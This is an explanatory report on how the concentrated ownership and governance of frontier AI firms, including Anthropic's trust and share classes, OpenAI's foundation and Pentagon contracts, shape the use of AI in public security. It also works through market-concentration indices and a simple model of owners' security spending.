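# How concentrated ownership of frontier AI affects its use in public security

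## The firms, the security agencies that use their systems, and how concentration is measured

Frontier AI firms train models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. In the United States the leading ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. These companies sell general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model that drafts sales letters can also summarise intercepted messages or look for flaws in the software of a power grid. Armed forces, intelligence services, police and cyber defenders have therefore become customers of a handful of companies whose main business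 is outside security.

Public security covers defence, intelligence, policing, border control and the protection of critical infrastructure, whether the state does the work itself or pays someone else to do it. Inside the firms, "security" usually means protecting the AI systems themselves from theft and misuse, and keeping them from acting outside their permitted scope. A model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable target for theft because whoever copies them can run the model. Such a theft can also threaten public security. If an army plans its operations with a model and a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, that service can run the same model and study its weaknesses.

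A firm that keeps its model's weights private can also set usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses of the model. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) describes two that Anthropic had in its dealings with the US military, one against mass domestic surveillance and the other against lethal autonomous weapons. The dispute over them has since gone to court.

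### Why there are so few firms

Training a model is a fixed cost, which a firm pays before it has any customers and which stays the same however many people use the model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what providers charge for running language models, gives an idea of how much this favours large providers. It regresses price on training cost (both in logarithms) and finds a coefficient of 0.432, so a model that cost twice as much to train sells for only about 35 percent more. The paper's explanation is that providers spread the cost over more users, which means a new firm without those users has to fund training some other way.

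AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a few companies supply most of the equipment. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), citing earlier reports, puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run these models, at over 90 percent. Nvidia in turn relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which has roughly 70 percent of its own market. Developers that cannot build data centres must rent them, and the three biggest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold 63 percent of that business, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain. Skilled people are scarce too. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with four frontier firms, it listed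 the firms' talent alongside their technology among the things it was buying.

Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that these conditions reinforce themselves. Large technology companies control computing power, training data, models and the channels through which products reach customers, and they can favour themselves over newcomers at each of these four points. For national security, he worries about a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses, so one flaw affects all of them at once. He does not treat more competition as always better, because thin profits leave little money for research. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, but AT&T also kept the answering machine off the market because it feared the device would hurt its telephone business.

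DeepSeek complicates the view that high training costs keep competitors out. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 63-fold gap in training cost between Chinese providers and others, and credits the design of the Chinese models, which use only part of the network for each input. If that is right, money is a smaller barrier than it appears. The support for this explanation is thin, however. The paper found no statistically significant regional difference in the price of computing (p = 0.228), but this does not show that there is no difference. Corrigan argues that DeepSeek supports his position, since a more varied American industry might have produced such a company.

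### What security agencies do with the models

The American military has the fullest public record of using these systems. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, runs a generative AI platform named GenAI.mil. Over 1.3 million of its personnel used the platform within five months, according to its May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. They wrote tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. That is roughly 15 to 75 prompts per person over five months, so use was wide but fairly shallow. The department also states in the release that the platform cut many tasks from months to days, but it names none of them. Warren objects that the department cites how much the platform is used as its evidence of success.

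The record is less specific about intelligence work. The May 2026 agreements put commercial models on classified networks, and the War Department lists intelligence as one of three purposes, along with warfighting and running the department. The models' stated job is data synthesis, which means reading more material than analysts could and condensing it into a picture of the situation. Warren asked the department whether the models also help choose targets, and whether it runs AI over bulk data about people in the United States, such as location records bought from commercial brokers. Analyzing such data would bring a military buyer close to police work.

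The Pentagon's plans included cyber defence from early on. An announcement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, describes a new office that would speed up the adoption of generative AI across 15 uses, from command and control to software development and cyber security. Four of these were to get pilots with frontier models, two for warfighting and two for administration. The announcement is evidence of intent, but it does not establish that a model has defended a military network.

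It is easier to establish that police and border agencies can buy frontier AI systems than that they use them. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI joined the General Services Administration schedule, the catalogue from which US federal agencies order, in July 2025. Federal police and border agencies can order from the schedule like any other federal agency.

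Most governments outside the United States and China have no frontier firm of their own, so they must decide whether to buy from a foreign firm or build their own model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) advises them against competing with commercial firms in fields that a few providers already dominate, such as programming, on which cyber defence relies heavily. A state's own model has a better chance where trust, local knowledge and accountability matter more than raw capability, as they do in much security work. The paper offers a framework for the decision but does not record what any foreign army or police force has bought.

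### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest way for a security agency to obtain frontier AI is to contract directly with the developer. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" by July 2026. DefenseScoop noted that the announcement left out what the prototypes would do. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) added agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) described the office as having greatly increased its commitment to commercial frontier AI. xAI was then two years old, and Mathews pointed out that it had last made the news when its chatbot praised Hitler.

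A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. Even if the government spent the full $800 million, the four awards would equal less than half a percent of data-centre investment, taking "hundreds of billions" to mean at least $200 billion. Judged by those awards, the Pentagon was a prestigious but small customer in 2025.

An agency can also get a model through a cloud provider, which hosts it in data centres the agency already rents, including those cleared for secret material. Or it can go through an integrator, a company that builds software around other companies' models. The CDAO used integrators alongside its direct awards. Combatant commands and the Joint Staff got models through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software, and the rest of the department got them inside data platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. When an agency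 uses an integrator, the developer may have no contract with the agency, and the developer's usage restrictions bind the agency only if the integrator passes them on.

By May 2026 the list of suppliers had changed. The War Department announced agreements with eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies" for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, by then in open dispute with the department, was not among them. Only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google clearly meet the definition of a frontier AI firm. Nvidia's main business is chips, Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly rent out computing, and Reflection, as Warren observed, had yet to release a model to the public.

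### How concentrated the market is

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and three equal firms score about 3,333. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight. In an example from the Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent score 2,600. Four equal firms would score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is easier to picture.

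In US merger policy, a market with an index above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated, and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, the antitrust agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, and the firms must show otherwise. Concentration itself is not illegal. The guidelines remain in use, including for AI. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, quotes a Federal Trade Commission lawyer saying so, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter, still relies on them.

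Estimates for AI vary widely because they measure different things. *Artificial Intelligence* counts the frontier models that each developer released in 2025 and gets an index near 490, which makes the field appear to have many competitors. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. The same paper gets about 1,150 from usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many firms' models, but cautions that one platform does not cover the whole market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calculates 2,086 for early 2026, down from 4,558 three years before, as OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. It calls the result "moderately concentrated", which fits the 2010 guidelines but not the current ones.

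Concentration is higher still when measured by spending. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56 percent, which alone adds 3,136 points to the concentration index. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the survey covered 100 executives, who expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take 53, 18 and 18 percent in 2026, and that a16z has invested in OpenAI.

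| What the estimate counts | Source of the shares or index | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | *Artificial Intelligence* | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter | *Artificial Intelligence* | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | *Artificial Intelligence* | 1,410 | 7 |
| Language-model providers, early 2026 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 2,086 | 5 |
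| Large companies' expected spending on models, 2026 | The Decoder | at least 3,457 | under 3 |
| Graphics processors | *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* | above 8,100 | barely more than 1 |

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships between companies and also finds the supply of models fairly concentrated. But its data collection started from 36 model providers, which would make them look central in any market. According to the paper, shares of revenue would probably show more concentration than its counts do.

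Revenue is the usual measure of market share, but it can overstate or understate a frontier firm's position. It understates a cheap rival's position because a customer who replaces an expensive model with DeepSeek's takes much more revenue from the old supplier than it gives to DeepSeek. The Justice Department's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* suggests counting units sold in such cases. Revenue also lags behind changes in use, because long contracts keep money going to firms that used to be more popular. In the a16z survey, Anthropic had gained more enterprise users than any other frontier lab since May 2025, while OpenAI still collected most of the spending.

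For a security agency, the larger error is probably defining the market too broadly. The Justice Department warns that a firm's share understates its importance when the market includes distant substitutes, and the Pentagon, which wants suppliers from the "American technology stack", would not consider a Chinese model a substitute. Removing DeepSeek's 13 percent from the 2,086 estimate and scaling the other shares back up to 100 percent raises the index to about 2,530. Even fewer firms are cleared for classified networks. If SpaceX, OpenAI and Google split the frontier-model work there equally, the index would be 3,333, but the actual split is not public. For finding software flaws before attackers do, only the most capable model available may be good enough, which could leave one or two sellers regardless of last year's revenue.

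### From control to accountability

Ownership affects public security through several links, the first of which is control. Ownership, the claim on a firm's profits, can be largely separate from control, the power to choose its directors and decide its actions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that has no financial stake but can elect most of the directors. It also describes a company belonging to the founders that is to hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters through a share that earns nothing.

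Guarding a model takes money and staff time and causes delays, while much of the damage from theft or misuse falls on people outside the firm. An owner who looks only at profit will therefore tend to guard it less than the public would want. Outside pressure can change how much the owner guards it. A rival's early release gives the firm more to lose by delaying, and governments put pressure on the firm as regulators and as buyers.

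An agency that has built its work around one model loses time and capability when it leaves, which gives the firm leverage over it. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", in effect admitting that it had been (Fortune, 2026). Courts, legislators and voters can hold a firm or an agency accountable only if they know what the two have agreed. Warren asked for the full text of all eight classified-network contracts by 20 July 2026. By her account, the department had until then disclosed little about their terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

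## Who has the final say in each firm

Stockholders elect a company's directors, the directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's account of the trust that elects most of its board, starts from this standard arrangement. Under it, executives make most decisions about military contracts, model releases and safeguards. Directors can overrule them, and whoever elects the directors can replace them, but both routes are slow and work only if someone outside management learns of the decision in time.

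Stockholders rarely decide whether a company takes on particular contracts. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, the board manages the company, and a stockholder resolution about a contract is normally only advisory.

Directors have wide legal discretion over which contracts their company accepts. At an ordinary company they must act in the interests of the company and its stockholders, but courts rarely second-guess an honest business judgment. A board can turn down a profitable contract if it thinks the deal would drive away staff or customers or damage the company's reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives them more grounds to refuse a contract but does not oblige them to do so. The firms differ more in who chooses their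 directors than in what the law requires of those directors.

| Firm | Who elects the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | What directors must consider | Who could block or force a security decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' company decides the other three | The board; the trust only by changing directors | Stockholders' finances, people the company affects, and the public benefit | A majority of the board |
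| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation elects all of them | The board; the foundation by changing directors | As at Anthropic, but only the mission on safety and security questions | The chief executive decides on releases; the foundation's safety committee can halt them |
| Alphabet (Google) | Stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes | The board | The company and its stockholders | Executives and the board; Page and Brin by changing directors |
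| Meta | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | The company and its stockholders | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Stockholders; voting power lies mainly with Elon Musk | Formally the board | The company and its stockholders | Musk |
| Chinese developers | Founders and investors, in varying proportions | The board or the owners | The company's interests, within state and Party policy | Founders, managers and the state |

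### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Ordinary investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company belonging to the seven co-founders owns the only Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that this share's voting weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Anthropic can therefore issue new shares without weakening the founders' control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say over the controlling vote.

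According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the Class F votes. Any four founders can therefore direct them, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct them alone. If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

The founders can also lose their power. If fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without paying for it. The board would then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so taking over the board would take longer.

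The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns the single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. The founders' share elects the other three, one of whom was chosen by investors with preferred shares before the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, adds that one of the trust's four seats has an extra approval requirement. The trust may therefore have full control over only three seats, one short of a majority.

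The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees objected to a contract, they could advise the board against it and, if that failed, replace the directors they had elected. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that this notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. The notice would matter if, for example, a government wanted its own copy of the weights.

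The trust can lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. According to loops, one of its four seats was still vacant in early October 2026 after a resignation in May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and serve renewable one-year terms. Four held office when Anthropic filed its prospectus: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist in a group that advises the US government on national security. Half of them thus have ties to the field in which Anthropic's military customers work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers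 the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Accounts differ on who can change the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. But loops found no stockholder override in the company's charter, which allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Any power to end the trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

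Since the listing, the founders have held 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, so no such vote can succeed against them. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. By thezvi's account, employees hold these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so the votes go mainly to staff who have given up part of their financial interest. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties must agree. If thezvi's reading is right, the trust is well protected from public investors but less so from founders with employee support.

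### What stockholders could do about a refused military contract

Suppose Anthropic's executives turn down a military contract because it would involve using Claude in a way that the company's usage restrictions forbid, and public stockholders want the revenue. The stockholders could start with a resolution asking the board to accept the contract. Even if every Class A share backed it, the resolution would get 49.9 percent of the votes, and the founders' company could defeat it alone. Public stockholders have a smaller share of the votes than that, because the founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares and share rights, going by the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those holdings are roughly a tenth of the company.

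The stockholders could next try to replace directors. They have no vote on the trust's four seats, and the founders' Class F votes decide the other three. The stockholders' best chance would be a tie among the founders, because the Class F votes would then follow the Class A votes, and a majority of Class A votes could win all three seats. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote, but if one left, the other six could split three to three. The new directors would still need at least one of the trust's directors to support the contract for it to be accepted.

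A takeover would face the same obstacle, because a bidder could buy every Class A share and still hold a minority of the votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the structure could hinder unwanted mergers and tender offers. Stockholders could also go to court, although Delaware law limits who may sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its interests.

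Investors who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public-benefit status, particularly after its dispute with the Pentagon. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the wealth of employees who own stock. This pressure would take time to build. According to Zinner, Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale alongside it, and had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026. But its longer-term commitments come to about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, so it has to care what investors think.

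None of this would stop Anthropic's executives from changing their minds and accepting the contract. The trust does not approve individual contracts, and the founders' share counts only in stockholder votes. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending decisions such as the release of a dangerous model to the board. Anthropic's voting structure can therefore protect a refusal from outside investors, but management decides whether to refuse. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

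### OpenAI's foundation and the crisis of 2023

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in a recapitalisation in October 2025. The foundation owns 26 percent of the corporation, but its power over the board does not depend on the size of its stake. Microsoft held about 27 percent after the recapitalisation but chooses no directors.

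The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the recapitalisation, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their not opposing it. One condition concerns model releases. After an internal group assesses the risks, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Another condition is that directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

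It is less clear how far these conditions apply to military contracts. Supplying an army with an unreliable model would presumably raise a safety question, but supplying a reliable one for surveillance might not, in which case Altman and the board could treat the contract like other business.

The committee's power also depends on how independent its members are. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made some exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

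In November 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors overturned a decision that the board had the legal power to make. At the time, the non-profit's board governed the business directly, and its directors had no duty to increase stockholders' profits. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's employees all pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The employees held equity in a company worth over $80 billion, and nearly all of them threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

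An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. A board that blocked a dangerous release and explained why might have more staff support. But employees could still resist in the same way if they had shares to protect and a large supplier was ready to hire them.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Its trustees are further from management than OpenAI's directors were, because they elect directors and do not choose the chief executive. But if those directors dismissed Dario Amodei, employees could still threaten to leave. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and, by thezvi's figures, more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, so even a partial walkout would be expensive.

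OpenAI was still privately owned when Anthropic listed. In November 2025 its finance chief said a listing was not in its near-term plans (Investor.bg, *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*), but by June 2026 it was moving ahead with plans to list, according to Fortune (2026). A listing could create pressure to change the 2025 conditions. A critic interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make a reasonable valuation hard to get.

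### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no trust or foundation above their boards. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin own shares that carry ten votes each. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, answers to a board that the two founders can replace if they vote together.

Ordinary directors' duties leave Google free to turn down military work or to permit it, and it has done both. In 2018 it chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. In February 2025 it dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons. It put neither decision to a stockholder vote.

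Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and holds about 61 percent of the votes, so the directors who could dismiss him need his support to keep their seats. For years the company resisted stockholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The stockholders were asking for more caution, and founder control shuts them out just as it shuts out investors who want faster profits.

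SpaceX has also gone public, and The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with Musk, the chief executive. SpaceX was launching satellites for the Pentagon long before it owned a frontier model. If Musk refused to let the Pentagon use Grok for a particular purpose, he could put that launch business at risk, whereas Anthropic has no comparable business to lose.

### Private ownership and state influence in China

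The leading Chinese developers are also mostly private companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of. At Alibaba, a listed company, a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of the directors. Zhipu has taken money from investment funds belonging to several city governments, so the state owns part of the company.

The state can also influence these companies without owning them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and its Company Law requires companies to provide for Communist Party organisations among their staff. State-backed funds have bought 1 percent stakes, often called golden shares, in subsidiaries of several internet companies, including Alibaba. Such a stake can come with a board seat and a say over content, which is far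 more influence than 1 percent of the votes would normally give.

An American firm can refuse a military customer and take the dispute to court, as Anthropic has done. A Chinese founder who tried this would have much weaker legal protection. But outsiders can't easily tell how often the authorities use their powers over AI developers, and a legal duty to cooperate does not prove that officials direct a particular release. Several Chinese firms also publish their models' weights, and neither the founder nor the Chinese government can take a published model back from a foreign army or police force that has downloaded it.

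### Investors who are also suppliers and rivals

Some of the companies with the most influence over Anthropic have no vote on its general matters. Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, by Zinner's account of the final prospectus, but their Class N shares don't carry that vote. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC also bought stock without that vote in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. Several of these seven companies supply the computing that Anthropic runs on, and some also back or build competing models.

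| Company | Financial interest in Anthropic | What it supplies | Competing interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 percent, non-voting | Main cloud provider; $110 billion of commitments | Develops its own models |
| Google | 13.4 percent, non-voting | Cloud computing and chips; $111 billion of commitments | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Non-voting shares | Cloud computing; $31 billion of commitments | Major investor in OpenAI |
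| Nvidia | Non-voting shares | Chips | Supplies most of Anthropic's rivals |
| SpaceX | Took no part in the private sale | Computing in its Colossus data centres | Grok |

Anthropic must pay the three cloud commitments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to thezvi, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Some of the money comes back to Anthropic as investment. In late 2025, after Anthropic had committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Investor.bg. Suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on certain financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for example, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

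The arrangement with SpaceX is the most awkward, because Musk both competes with Anthropic and rents it computing capacity. Anthropic announced that it had obtained access to chips in two SpaceX data centres, Colossus 1 and 2. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reports that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice and estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. That is less than 5 percent of what Anthropic kept from its share sales, so finding enough spare capacity within 90 days might be harder than paying for it.

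The five companies in the table above also compete with Anthropic for government work, and all are among the eight suppliers for the Pentagon's classified networks. They could gain military business from Anthropic's exclusion, but the large investors among them would lose far more if Anthropic failed. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters gave before the listing, Amazon's stake would be worth about $219 billion, roughly a thousand times the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards. SpaceX has less reason to protect Anthropic. It would lose rent if Anthropic left, but Grok would face a weaker rival.

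A cloud provider can affect public security more directly. If Amazon or Microsoft stopped offering Claude to government customers, agencies that use it through that company's cloud would lose that access, even if Anthropic wanted to keep serving them.

### The case for and against founder and trust control

Supporters of these structures want to protect AI firms from investors who would accept more risk for a quicker return. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the outside lawyers who drafted the trust start from the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic now warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public-benefit purpose. That would be harder for a company whose stockholders could vote out the board the following year.

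Founder control has not obviously hurt investors either. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of voting stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because the most promising companies are the ones that can demand such terms from investors. Stock returns are also a poor guide to security, since they leave out most harm to outsiders.

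Critics worry that so few people hold power at Anthropic, with so few checks on them. Four founders can decide any general vote, and the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, a seat on that committee. All members of the audit and compensation committees are independent directors.

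Whether founder control is good for public security depends largely on whom one trusts to refuse a government. Founders who can keep a model out of mass surveillance can also withhold it from a defence programme that an elected government has lawfully chosen, and voters cannot remove them. Giving public stockholders the decision would not make it more democratic, because nobody elected them either and their main interest in a military contract is the revenue. In practice, these structures also guard mainly against outside investors. Executives can still sign a contract, employees can threaten to leave, and suppliers can withdraw computing power, all without needing shareholder votes.

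## What an owner gains and loses by spending on security

A firm's security investment is the money, staff time and delay it accepts to guard a model, and in return it avoids losses. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, the firm may lose customers, part of its lead over competitors and some of its stock-market value, and it may face lawsuits. Other people can lose much more. For example, a criminal group running a stolen model without safeguards could attack hospitals that were never the firm's customers. Economists call such damage to outsiders external harm.

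### How much a profit-seeking owner would spend

Suppose a firm spends x on security over the commercial life of a model. A simple assumption about the chance of a serious breach is

p(x) = p₀·e^(−x/k)

Here p₀ is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing, and k measures how expensive it is to reduce that chance. Each halving of the risk costs about 0.69k, so each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before it, and no amount of spending brings it to zero.

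If a breach would cost the owner L, the owner's total expected cost is the spending plus the expected loss:

C(x) = x + p₀·e^(−x/k)·L

The owner should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. At that point the derivative of C is zero:

1 − (p₀·L/k)·e^(−x/k) = 0, which gives x* = k·ln(p₀·L/k)

This holds only if p₀·L is greater than k. Otherwise even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the owner spends nothing. Substituting x* into the first formula gives a remaining risk of k/L. An owner who counts a loss ten times as large therefore accepts a tenth of the risk and spends only about 2.3k more.

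Suppose, using invented numbers, that p₀ is 10 percent, k is $100 million, and a breach would cost the owner $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. An owner who counts only its own $5 billion loss spends about $161 million, which leaves a 2 percent risk. If the owner counts the full $50 billion, the best amount to spend is about $391 million, which leaves a 0.2 percent risk.

Spending the extra $230 million would reduce the expected harm to other people by $810 million. It would save the owner only $90 million of expected losses, so the owner would be $140 million worse off. A well-informed owner who cares only about profit would not spend it.

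An owner who counts each dollar of external harm as 20 cents spends about $264 million on security and leaves a risk of about 0.7 percent. This achieves roughly 70 percent of the possible reduction in risk for 45 percent of the extra money. The owner gives up about $39 million in expected profit and reduces expected harm to other people by about $579 million.

Security spending, x, should also include sales lost to delay. If waiting a month to finish security work cost the firm $200 million in sales, that loss alone would exceed the $161 million that the profit-seeking owner is willing to spend.

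### How ownership changes the calculation

Most claims about ownership and security concern L, the loss the owner counts. The table applies several of these claims to the same hypothetical firm.

| What the owner faces (invented figures) | Loss counted | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses only | $5 billion | $161 million | 2.0% |
| Its own losses, and external harm at a weight of 0.2 | $14 billion | $264 million | 0.7% |
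| All harm, at full weight | $50 billion | $391 million | 0.2% |
| Liability for all harm, but the firm is worth only $20 billion | $20 billion | $300 million | 0.5% |
| Half the market, and $20 billion of extra damage to the whole industry | $15 billion | $271 million | 0.7% |
| No rivals for its customers to move to | $2 billion | $69 million | 5.0% |
| Its own losses, arriving five years later | $2.4 billion | $86 million | 4.2% |

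Under limited liability, stockholders can lose only what they invested, and the company cannot pay out more than it has. If a firm worth $20 billion were legally liable for $50 billion of harm, it would ignore the other $30 billion. This cap matters most for small developers and for very large disasters. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported before Anthropic's listing, a $50 billion bill would take about 3 percent of the company's value, so the cap would have no effect on a harm of that size. The cap also doesn't matter if victims cannot win compensation, because the firm then ignores their losses anyway.

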